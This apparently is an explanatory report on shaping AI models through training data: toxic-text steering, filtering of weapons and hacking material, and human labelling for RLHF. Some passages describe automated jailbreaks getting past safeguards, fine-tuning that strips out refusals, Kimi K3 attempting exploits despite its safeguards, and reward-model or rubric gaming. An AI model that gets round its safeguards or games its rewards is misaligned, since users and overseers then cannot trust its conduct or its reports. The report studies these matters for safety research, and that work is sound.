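In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied what happens after pretraining. They suspected that a model pretrained on more toxic text would be easier to correct, because it would represent toxicity more distinctly.

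Their reasoning starts from how a model stores concepts. As it reads, a model computes long lists of numbers called activations, and a concept often corresponds to a particular direction in the space that those numbers define. A model has more concepts to store than it has dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If the direction for toxicity lies close to the one for, say, anatomy, suppressing the first will disturb the second. The paper measures the overlap, or entanglement, of concept *i* as

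entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*| over all other concepts *j*

where each *v* is a concept's direction, scaled to length 1. A value of 0 means that the concept is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it lies on the same line as another.

Li and colleagues first trained a tiny model with four dimensions on artificial sequences containing 12 such concepts. Concepts that were rare in the data were more entangled than the rest. As the researchers added examples, the rare concepts' entanglement fell towards the average for the others, about 0.8.

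They then trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters. The clean text was C4, and the toxic text came from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for extreme content. They kept the amount of C4 constant and added enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the mixture. The mixtures ranged from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens, and they trained two models on each.

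To see whether toxicity had become easier to locate, the team trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to tell toxic from harmless text using only the activations at one point in the model. They used 8,960 labelled texts to train one probe for each of the model's 384 attention heads, the components that relate words to one another. Probes on the model trained with 25% 4chan data were, on average, only about one percentage point more accurate than those on the C4-only model. The more useful difference was that the 4chan model had more heads whose probes were highly accurate.

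The correction method, called steering, shifts the activations of the 30 best of those heads away from the toxic direction while the model writes. Stronger steering means a larger shift. Li and colleagues compared steering with a prompt asking for respectful language and with two kinds of fine-tuning, one on written answers and one on preference data. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen and on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings that tend to draw out toxic endings. It also shows the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts ordinary web text. Lower is better in every column.

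| Treatment | ToxiGen: C4 only | ToxiGen: 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts: C4 only | RealToxicityPrompts: 10% 4chan | Loss: C4 only | Loss: 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Written answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference data | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
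| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

Without treatment, the model trained partly on 4chan was more toxic than the model trained only on C4. With weak steering, it became much less toxic than the C4-only model, with almost no increase in loss. The steered models were least toxic when 4chan made up 10% of the training data. Above 10%, their toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered C4-only model. Li and colleagues present 10% as the best proportion for a model and dataset of this size, and advise developers to find the best proportion for their own.

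Strong steering made the 4chan model worse at predicting text. Its loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which is like going from choosing among 14 equally likely next tokens to choosing among 25. A fair comparison of the two models therefore requires roughly equal losses. With medium steering, the 4chan model had a loss of 2.85, close to the 2.88 of the C4-only model with strong steering. At those settings, the 4chan model was far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan model's advantage is clear at low steering strengths, but at high ones it depends on the test.

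Two other results are weaker than they look. The paper reports that moderate amounts of 4chan data did not harm general ability, and scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, rose from 31.2% to 32.8%. But guessing would score 25%, so the models had little ability to lose. The team also attacked the models with automatically generated prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 requests against the C4-only model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance.

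### Whether the result applies to commercial chatbots

Li and colleagues' finding is good evidence that toxic text *can* make a small model easier to correct. They call it a definitive answer to whether developers should filter toxic text, but their study differs from Meta's case in several ways.

Scale is one of them. The largest Llama 2 had about 70 times as many parameters as these models and was trained on roughly 100 times as much text. A larger model has more dimensions in which to keep concepts apart, so it might gain less from extra toxic examples. It may also have enough of them already, since the 10% mixture contained only about 2 billion tokens of 4chan, while Meta's measurement implies about 4 billion toxic tokens in Llama 2's data. Leaving ordinary web text unfiltered might therefore be sufficient if the number of examples matters, but if their share matters, 0.2% is far below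 any share that helped in the experiment.

The benefit also depends on the later training. After fine-tuning on written answers, the 4chan model's ToxiGen score was only 1.6 points below the C4-only model's. After training on preference data, it was 11.4 points below, a more encouraging result because developers commonly use such data. However, the team used general collections of answers and preferences, whereas Meta added about 100,000 examples chosen for safety. The experiment therefore did not test Meta's claim that unfiltered text reduces the number of safety examples a developer needs.

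Open weights are the most serious difficulty. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can steer every answer, but someone who downloads the weights can leave the steering out. Fine-tuning is part of the weights, but further training can undo it. Li and colleagues cite 2023 research by Qi and others showing that this can happen even when the person retraining the model means no harm. They also cite 2024 work by Lee and others, which found that preference training bypasses the mechanism behind toxic output without removing it. Once the correction is gone, the model is closer to its base version, and the base model trained with 4chan data scored 46.1 for toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts, against 31.2 for the one trained on C4 alone.

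The argument for keeping toxic text is therefore stronger for a closed model than for an open one, yet Meta made it for Llama 2, whose base models anyone could adapt. Filtering has an advantage for a model that strangers will retrain, because they would have to supply the missing text themselves. Closed models can also be made to produce forbidden content. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* from April 2026 reports that automated attackers that adapted over several turns obtained content that broke Meta's rules 44.6% of the time, though the test covered many kinds of forbidden content besides toxic language.

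### Labelling or rewriting toxic text

*A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes two alternatives to deleting toxic text from pretraining data or leaving it unchanged. Developers can add demonstrations of safe behaviour, or they can annotate toxic text so that the model learns to recognise it.

Li and colleagues tested an annotation method that Prabhumoye and others proposed in 2023. A sentence before each passage states whether the passage is toxic, and the operator later begins every prompt with the non-toxic label. Without steering, this lowered the ToxiGen score from 41.4 to 19.0 but the RealToxicityPrompts score only from 31.2 to 30.1. It also raised the loss to 2.73. Weak steering of the 4chan model did better on all three measures.

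Developers can also rewrite toxic text. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024) presents a method for public-domain text that combines a toxicity classifier with prompts for generating synthetic text from toxic sources. The method is meant to reduce harm while keeping the vast majority of the collection, because public-domain text is scarce. A developer using the whole web can discard everything toxic and still have enough text to train a model, but one restricted to public-domain works has much less to spare.

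## Removing weapons and hacking material before training

Some developers also filter training data to stop a model from learning how to make weapons or break into computers. A weapons filter is meant to leave the model unable to help even a skilled and determined user, whereas a toxicity filter is meant to change how the model tends to write.

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and further training can undo the refusals, as it can undo safety training against toxic text. If the model never learned the material, undoing its refusals exposes much less dangerous information.

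Dangerous text is hard to separate from useful science because much of the knowledge is dual-use, meaning that people can apply it for good or for harm. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives the example of virology, which can help a researcher create a vaccine or help a malicious one design a deadly pathogen. A weapons filter's false positives are therefore mostly texts on biology, chemistry and computer security, where a capable model could do a lot of good.

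### A two-stage filter for biology

The most detailed public test comes from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, working with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained several models, some on ordinary data and some on data without text related to biological threats. They then attacked the models to see whether the missing knowledge would come back.

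They defined that knowledge using WMDP-Bio, a public set of expert-written multiple-choice questions on subjects such as the genetics of viruses and the history of bioweapons. The answers are harmless, but someone who knows them is more likely to know dangerous things too. All the paper's results concern this proxy knowledge.

The filter has two stages:

- **Word list.** A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 documents on biothreat topics. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stays in the training data. About 92% of the pretraining documents passed this stage.
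- **Classifier.** A small model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, reads the remaining 8% and removes those that it scores as proxy material.

Because the classifier reads so few documents, it used only an estimated 0.83% of the computing that went into training the language model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

Each model trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then on 50 billion tokens of more specialised material. The team used different filters for the two steps and did not apply both filtering stages throughout.

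| Model | Web text | Specialised text |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No filter | No filter |
| Strong filter | Word list only, removing 8.42% of documents | Word list only, removing 9.36% |
| Weak filter | Word list only, removing 8.42% of documents | Word list, then classifier, removing 4.96% |

O'Brien and colleagues used only the word list to filter the web text, which made up 91% of the training tokens, for both filtered models. The list removed about the same proportion of documents as Google's list had removed from C4. In the specialised text, the classifier would have kept about 47% of the documents that the list flagged, so if the classifier was right, nearly half of those flags were mistakes. The researchers say they preferred removing too much to missing something.

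### What the filtered models knew

Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The models given filtered data trained on a little of it more than once to reach that total.

A model can beat chance on WMDP-Bio without knowing the biology. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score 25%, but the team found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore built two stricter versions. One keeps only the 868 questions that other language models could not answer from the options alone. The other has 1,076 questions and makes the model judge each answer separately, without seeing the options together.

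On the first version of the test, the filtered models scored below the baseline, but scores fell further with a rival method called circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. On the second version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The paper reports no loss on unrelated tests, which covered reading comprehension, common sense and 53 subjects of the MMLU exam.

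These models are small by current standards. The team stopped training them once the baseline reached 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, and never turned them into chatbots. The team measured high-school and college biology separately and describes the filter's effects on general ability as minor, but exams at that level can't show whether a working virologist would miss the material the filter removed.

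### Retraining the models and supplying the answers

O'Brien and colleagues then tested whether someone who had downloaded the weights could restore the removed knowledge. They fine-tuned the models on the same 24,453 documents that had supplied the word list, for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models learned some of the material but still scored below the unfiltered baseline. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps.

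Companies often fine-tune open models on their own documents, so safeguards also need to survive harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' scores on biothreat questions.

The authors admit that a limit of 10,000 steps is less impressive than it sounds. Anyone who can run 100 steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. The authors argue that finding good training text is harder, since WMDP and its datasets cost over $200,000 to make and truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble. That is plausible, but they did not measure how much text an attacker needs. Filtering also leaves the original pages on the public web, so an attacker only has to find and sort them.

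Filtering the training data did not stop models from using information supplied in the prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and included the relevant abstract with each question. Filtered and unfiltered models both answered well. Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

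O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can search for such a passage could read it without a model. This was more reassuring in 2025, when most people used a model to answer single questions. A model working as an agent can find dozens of papers, compare their methods and plan the next step. It does expert work for an attacker as well as searching, and much of that help depends on general skill that filtering does not remove.

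The team also had a language model rewrite the biothreat documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last stage of training. This did no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that the false documents made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

*Deep Ignorance* also suggests why these results differ from those on toxic text. Li and colleagues had found that training on 4chan posts made a small model easier to correct, which suggests that a model needs some bad examples. O'Brien and colleagues speculate that this holds for tendencies that require no precise facts, such as being abusive or going along with harmful requests. Specialised knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a model cannot make up for their removal by learning from the rest of the data. In support, they tested another group's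 models, trained without toxic and harmful text, and found that these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

### Anthropic's experiment and the 33% figure

Anthropic published a similar experiment in August 2025. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) tried to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. They trained models in pairs, one on filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples.

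The team first compared several classifiers on documents that a language model had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions did best, scoring 0.96 on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful documents caught with the share of flagged documents that are harmful. Running a model that large over a whole training corpus would have cost too much, so the team fine-tuned a much smaller one, which scored 0.94.

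The classifiers' test scores were a poor predictor of how well the filtering worked. When the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second check on the small model's decisions, the language model trained on the filtered data had slightly more knowledge of weapons than one trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents they used to test the classifiers.

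With the small classifier alone, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Chen and colleagues describe this as a reduction of 33% "relative" to a random baseline. Guessing scores 25%, so they count only the points above that:

- Unfiltered model: 33.7 − 25 = 8.7 points above guessing
- Filtered model: 30.8 − 25 = 5.8 points above guessing
- Relative reduction: 1 − (5.8 ÷ 8.7) = 33%

In absolute terms, accuracy fell by 2.9 percentage points. Subtracting the score expected from guessing is reasonable, because a model with no knowledge would still get a quarter of the questions right. But it turns a small change into a large percentage that is sensitive to measurement error. Each accuracy figure has a stated margin of 0.4 points, so if the two errors went in opposite directions, the relative reduction could be anywhere from 25% to 41%.

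The figures also imply that the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. If a model either knows an answer or guesses at random among four, then

share of answers known = (accuracy − 25) ÷ 75

This gives 11.6% for the unfiltered model and 7.7% for the filtered one. The experiment is decent evidence that filtering can remove some weapons knowledge, but the unfiltered model had little to begin with, and the filtered model retained two-thirds of that amount.

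Chen and colleagues found no significant drop in general knowledge, writing, code, or school-level chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were too noisy to interpret. They describe the models as medium-sized without giving a number and do not state how much text the filter removed. They left resistance to fine-tuning for later work.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Both experiments kept or removed whole documents, which wastes text when only a sentence is unwanted. For example, if an article about growing lettuce in water mentions *E. coli* once, a document filter has to either discard the whole article or keep the mention.

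In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered only the unwanted tokens. Their models were too small to have measurable dangerous abilities, so they targeted medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. They tested two methods. In loss masking, the model reads the medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees it.

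Labelling single tokens is harder than labelling documents, because "virus" may refer to a disease or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They selected 600 features about medicine and marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of them. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that it could cover all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". They trained a small classifier on these labels, since running the autoencoder over the entire corpus would have taken too much compute.

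The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. When both methods reduced medical knowledge equally, filtering by token harmed knowledge of biology less than filtering by document. This advantage grew with model size. The largest model trained with token removal predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

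The filtered models scored close to chance on two medical licensing and entrance exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology but not in other subjects. The models trained with token filtering gave far fewer correct answers to ordinary health questions, and one model's answer included the claim that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Token removal was also harder to reverse by retraining than document filtering was. The researchers compared both with unlearning, a kind of fine-tuning meant to erase knowledge from a finished model. To bring the largest model's medical predictions back to normal, an attacker needed 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after unlearning, but only 1.5 times as many after document filtering. *Deep Ignorance* reported a much larger advantage for document filtering, although the two studies used different subjects, attacks and measures.

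Removing knowledge of a subject from the training data can make it easier to train a model to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The model with token removal refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered one, without refusing more of the others. The model with document filtering refused both kinds at similar rates. Rathi and Radford attribute the improvement to a model's ability to easily tell familiar words from unfamiliar ones. That ability is little help with toxic text, which consists mostly of words that also occur in harmless text, and filtering out toxic text makes a model worse at recognising toxicity. The filtered models also struggled to tell neurology from infectious disease, so a developer could not easily train them to refuse one medical topic and answer another.

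Some of these gains may not carry over to weapons. Medicine is a large subject with its own vocabulary, and it is probably easier to separate from biology than weapons research is from vaccine research. Rathi and Radford found that even a few more wrong labels made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can compensate, but it also makes the model worse at everything else. They add that far larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

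### A removable module for each subject

Filtering produces one model with fixed gaps in its knowledge, so a developer that wanted one version for a vetted virology laboratory and another for the public would have to pretrain twice. Anthropic and the research company AE Studio have tested Gradient-Routed Auxiliary Modules (GRAM), a method that aims to produce both versions from a single training run.

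GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the model and divides them into modules, one for each dual-use subject. The model learns from general text in the usual way. When it trains on text about virology, it can use everything it has learned to make predictions, but only the virology module changes, so knowledge of virology collects there. After training, the developer can keep the module for trusted users and delete it for everyone else. Four modules, each present or absent, give 2⁴ = 16 versions of the model.

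The researchers first tested this on children's stories sorted by topic, then on web text, code and scientific papers. The second test covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a little-used programming language. Deleting a subject's module removed the model's knowledge of that subject about as well as filtering out the text, and the removal held up about equally well against a small amount of retraining. General performance did not fall. The results held at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and deleting a module made a bigger difference in larger models.

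GRAM still depends on someone deciding which text counts as virology, so it does not avoid the labelling problem. Methods of this type may cope better with mistakes, though. Rathi and Radford point out that the model itself can, in principle, learn to sort mislabelled text.

Anthropic calls the results preliminary. It has not used GRAM in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. The tests measured how well the models predicted text, which is only an indirect measure of whether they could help with a real task. Anthropic also warns that some dual-use abilities may be so entangled with general knowledge that neither GRAM nor filtering could separate them.

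### OpenAI's and Moonshot's open models

Data removal matters most for open-weight models, which their developers cannot withdraw after release. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the pretraining data for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. Outsiders have little information for judging the filter. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that have mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, and write that none of the four gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result.

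The Chinese company Moonshot has published more about how it removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises the company's account. Moonshot noticed that the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws during training, although nobody had set out to teach it that. The company traced the skill to security material in the general data of an intermediate training stage and in the tasks used for reinforcement learning. It removed this material from both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

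These are later stages of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a further-trained version of the earlier Kimi K3, so it started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining. The case therefore shows what a developer can achieve without starting again, but provides little evidence about filtering before pretraining.

Moonshot tested the effect on recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the model chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

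| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained with the security material | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

Removing the material doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the version trained with that material had improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 points, and the removal eliminated only 9.5 of them, so most of the improvement came from training that Moonshot kept. This fits Anthropic's warning about entanglement, since a model that can find and fix a fault in unfamiliar code has many of the skills needed to exploit one.

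According to Maier, Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid releasing open weights that advance what AI can do in hacking, which is more modest than making the model harmless, and it compares K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal also moved the model from ahead of DeepSeek's to behind it. The removal worked by that standard, but the standard allows open models to keep getting better at hacking as long as closed models do so first.

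A government test gives some idea of how much hacking ability remains after the removal. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes trials by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) on three simulated computer networks. K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June 2026, though neither model completed the hardest network. AISI did not test the version trained with the security material, so its results do not show how much the removal reduced the model's hacking ability.

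Refusals offered little protection in the previous model, Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits in British and American government tests, according to NIST, the US standards agency.

### Why Anthropic chose other safeguards

Anthropic has chosen to rely on classifiers that screen prompts and answers, rather than on data filtering, to prevent the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It can update the classifiers when somebody finds a way round them. Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at the company, explained the decision in a 2026 post on X. Wei wrote that removing only text directly about such weapons had "relatively small effects" on what the models could do, and that broader filtering had mixed results. Effective filtering would probably have meant removing so much biology and chemistry that the models became far less useful to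 scientists. Wei also expected filtering to matter less as models do more of their own research with search tools.

The post contains no figures, so it is hard to compare with the published experiments. Wei's point about narrow filtering is consistent with the 2.9-point drop that Chen and colleagues measured. The point about broad filtering seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, where a word list that removed one document in 12 brought some biothreat scores down to chance with little apparent loss of other abilities, but the two concern different losses. A 6.9-billion-parameter model has no research ability to lose, while scientists use Anthropic's models for work far beyond a college exam.

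Like the case for keeping toxic text, Wei's argument is stronger for a closed model than for an open one. But closed developers could avoid some of the harm to science by offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to vetted users, as Rathi and Radford suggest. In their experiments, most of the effect of filtering appeared early in training, so they expect that a developer could teach the removed material to a finished model fairly cheaply instead of pretraining a second one. They think restoring the material would still be expensive for an attacker, who would need the weights, the computing power and the text.

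## OpenAI's labellers, from 40 contractors to hired professionals

Filtering leaves a developer with text to pretrain on, but people still have to show the model what a good answer looks like. To do this for InstructGPT, a family of models that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and the data-labelling company Scale AI, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022).

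Candidates had to pass a screening test with four parts:

- They marked texts as sensitive or not, and OpenAI compared their marks with its researchers'.
- They ranked several answers to the same prompt, again for comparison with the researchers.
- They wrote replies to a few delicate prompts, which the researchers scored from 1 to 7.
- They listed the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech.

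OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement on the marking and ranking and a score of 6 for the written replies, but made the final choice subjectively. It included the last part of the test because it could not legally select contractors by demographic group. The test favoured people who already judged answers as OpenAI's researchers did, and Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the models learned the preferences of this group, not human values in general. Of the 19 labellers who answered a later survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three-quarters were under 35.

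### What the labellers wrote and ranked

OpenAI's customers rarely gave its earlier model, GPT-3, direct instructions, so the labellers had to write the first prompts themselves. Later prompts came mostly from customers who tried early versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's test site, where the company repeatedly notified them that it could train on what they typed.

| Dataset | What labellers did | Prompts from labellers | Prompts from customers | Total |
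|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers | Wrote the answer the model should give | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 |
| Rankings | Put four to nine answers in order | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 |
| Reinforcement learning | Nothing, because a model scored the answers | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 |

The set of written answers was small for its 12,725 prompts. The team made several training examples from a single instruction from a labeller, and the answers averaged only 38 tokens for labellers' prompts and 88 for customers'. The answers total about 620,000 tokens, including the examples that OpenAI held back for checking, while Olmo 3's pretraining data is nearly ten million times larger.

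OpenAI asked the labellers to work out what the user wanted and to skip prompts that were too unclear. It told them to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when producing training data, but to reverse that order for the final evaluation.

### How a ranking becomes a training signal

Suppose a user asks "Should I see a doctor about this wart?" and the model writes four answers. A labeller ranks them from best to worst as A, B, C and D. Four answers form six pairs, and the ranking shows which answer the labeller preferred in each.

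OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, which reads a prompt and an answer and gives the answer a score. If *r*₁ is the score of the answer that the labeller preferred and *r*₂ the score of the other, then

predicted probability of the labeller's choice = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

loss = −ln(predicted probability), averaged over all the pairs in the ranking

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the loss. Suppose the model initially scores A at 1, B at 2, C at 0 and D at −1.

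| Labeller's choice | Score difference | Predicted probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| A over C | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |
| A over D | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B over C | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| B over D | 3 | 95% | 0.05 |
| C over D | 1 | 73% | 0.31 |

The average loss is 0.37, and more than half of it comes from the one pair the reward model ranks incorrectly. Training therefore mainly raises A's score and lowers B's. If A's score rose to 2 and B's fell to 1, the average loss would drop to 0.21.

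A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so the labellers' 33,207 rankings contained up to 1.2 million comparisons. Comparisons from the same ranking are not independent, because each answer appears in several pairs. When the team shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted, learning the examples too closely to score new ones well. Treating each ranking as one training example prevented the overfitting and took less computation.

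In the reinforcement learning stage, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score when InstructGPT moved too far from the version trained on written answers:

reward = score − *β* × ln(*p*ₙₑₓₜ ÷ *p*ₛₜₐᵣₜ)

Here *p*ₛₜₐᵣₜ is the probability that the starting version gives to the answer, *p*ₙₑₓₜ is the probability under the version in training, and *β* sets the size of the penalty. Without the penalty, the model could drift towards odd text that the reward model scores too highly.

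### What the labels changed

Labellers preferred answers from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When the two models were the same size, they chose InstructGPT's answer 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. In tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contained all the information needed, InstructGPT invented facts 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

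The small model's advantage was that it had learned to follow instructions, for which a few tens of thousands of examples were enough. It is unlikely to have held more knowledge than a model over 100 times its size. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN, a collection of free public datasets that Google's researchers had rephrased as instructions, but labellers preferred InstructGPT's answers 78% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public datasets favour tasks that a computer can mark, such as classification, whereas 57% of customers' prompts were for open-ended writing or ideas.

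OpenAI hired a second group of labellers, who contributed no training data, because those who had helped to train InstructGPT might be inclined to like its answers. The second group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first. Both groups came from the same suppliers, so this is only weak evidence about the wider public.

Labellers who produced the training data agreed on which answer was better 72.6% of the time. If they never declared ties, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, which makes Cohen's kappa about 0.45, close to the 0.46 for the two students in the 2026 audit of toxicity filters. The reward model learned from these inconsistent judgements. In a separate test, reward models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time.

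### The Kenyan workers who labelled abusive text

OpenAI also needed labels for text that a chatbot should not produce. In November 2021 it began sending tens of thousands of passages to Sama, an outsourcing firm based in San Francisco with workers in Kenya. *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023) is a TIME investigation of the project, based on payslips, internal documents and interviews with four of the workers.

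About three dozen people in three teams labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI used their labels to train a detector that it later built into ChatGPT. The company told TIME that the work also contributed to efforts to remove toxic text from training data.

Sama disputed much of what the workers said about their conditions.

| | TIME's findings | Sama's reply |
|---|---|---|
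| Passages per nine-hour shift | 150 to 250 | 70 |
| Take-home pay per hour | $1.32 to $2 | $1.46 to $3.74 |
| Counselling | Rare and unhelpful, and two workers said they could only attend group sessions | Individual and group sessions with licensed therapists at any time |

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, six to nine times what the labellers took home. Sama said the fee also covered infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was then $1.52 an hour. All four workers said the work had scarred them mentally, and one had recurring visions after reading a graphic passage about sexual abuse. OpenAI replied that it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health care. It said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

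Sama ended the project in February 2022, eight months early. It said it withdrew because OpenAI had asked for images in illegal categories as part of a separate pilot. OpenAI said it never intended to collect images of child sexual abuse and called the request a miscommunication. The workers recalled that their managers had instead blamed TIME's earlier investigation into Sama's work for Facebook. Most of the workers moved to lower-paid projects and lost a monthly bonus of about $70, while others lost their jobs.

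These conditions matter for the quality of the labels as well as for the workers. A labeller who handles 150 to 250 passages a shift has between two and four minutes for each. Some passages were well over 1,000 words long and would take more than four minutes to read at an ordinary pace. If the workers' figures are right, they may have labelled some long passages without reading them to the end.

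Other passages were hard to label at any speed. One worker asked OpenAI whether a story counted as sexual violence if the victim of an assault later seemed to consent, and the documents TIME saw contain no answer. A classifier trained on such labels can apply one person's guess to millions of web pages. Every toxicity classifier depends on judgements like these, made by people or by a model trained on people's judgements, so some of its false positives and false negatives result from the labellers' instructions and workload.

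Google has also relied on outside firms, as OpenAI did with Sama. Perrigo lists Google, Meta and Microsoft among Sama's data-labelling clients, and GlobalLogic, a subsidiary of Japan's Hitachi, has supplied people to rate the answers of Google's Gemini chatbot.

### Why developers began hiring professionals

OpenAI has since sought labellers with professional experience. The *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company "worked with experienced professionals to create data representing real-world knowledge work". The summary does not give their number, their fields or the vendors that recruited them.

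Most public information about this work comes from the recruits. Dzieza (2026) spoke to more than 30 of them for *You Could Be Next*, an article in The Verge and New York Magazine. Many worked through Mercor, which was founded in 2023 to match engineers with employers and now sells training data. Its clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals use its platform each week, and Scale AI claims a pool of more than 700,000 graduates.

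Dzieza traces the demand to a weakness in the older method of training on labellers' ratings, which produced chatbots that sounded clever but were often unreliable. Programming was an exception, because a computer can check whether code runs, which lets a model improve by trial and error. No such test exists for legal briefs or financial plans, so developers pay professionals to write tests for them.

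The usual result is a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer must contain. A financial adviser's rubric for a retirement plan might give three points for calculating the tax on each withdrawal, two for keeping a cash reserve and one for explaining the risks clearly. A plan that met every criterion except the reserve would score 4 out of 6, or 67%. A model or a person who is not an adviser can apply the rubric.

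Rubrics also make expensive advice cheaper to use. If the adviser charges $150 an hour and takes four hours to write a rubric, it costs $600, or 60 cents for each of 1,000 attempts by the model. Paying the adviser to spend ten minutes on every attempt would cost $25 each time. But the model earns points only for what the adviser thought to list, so a plan that assumed an impossible rate of return could still get full marks.

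Dzieza describes several other products of this work:

- Golden outputs are ideal answers to a prompt. Ouyang's contractors wrote similar answers, but a professional may now spend hours on one task.
- Reasoning traces explain each step towards the ideal answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself.
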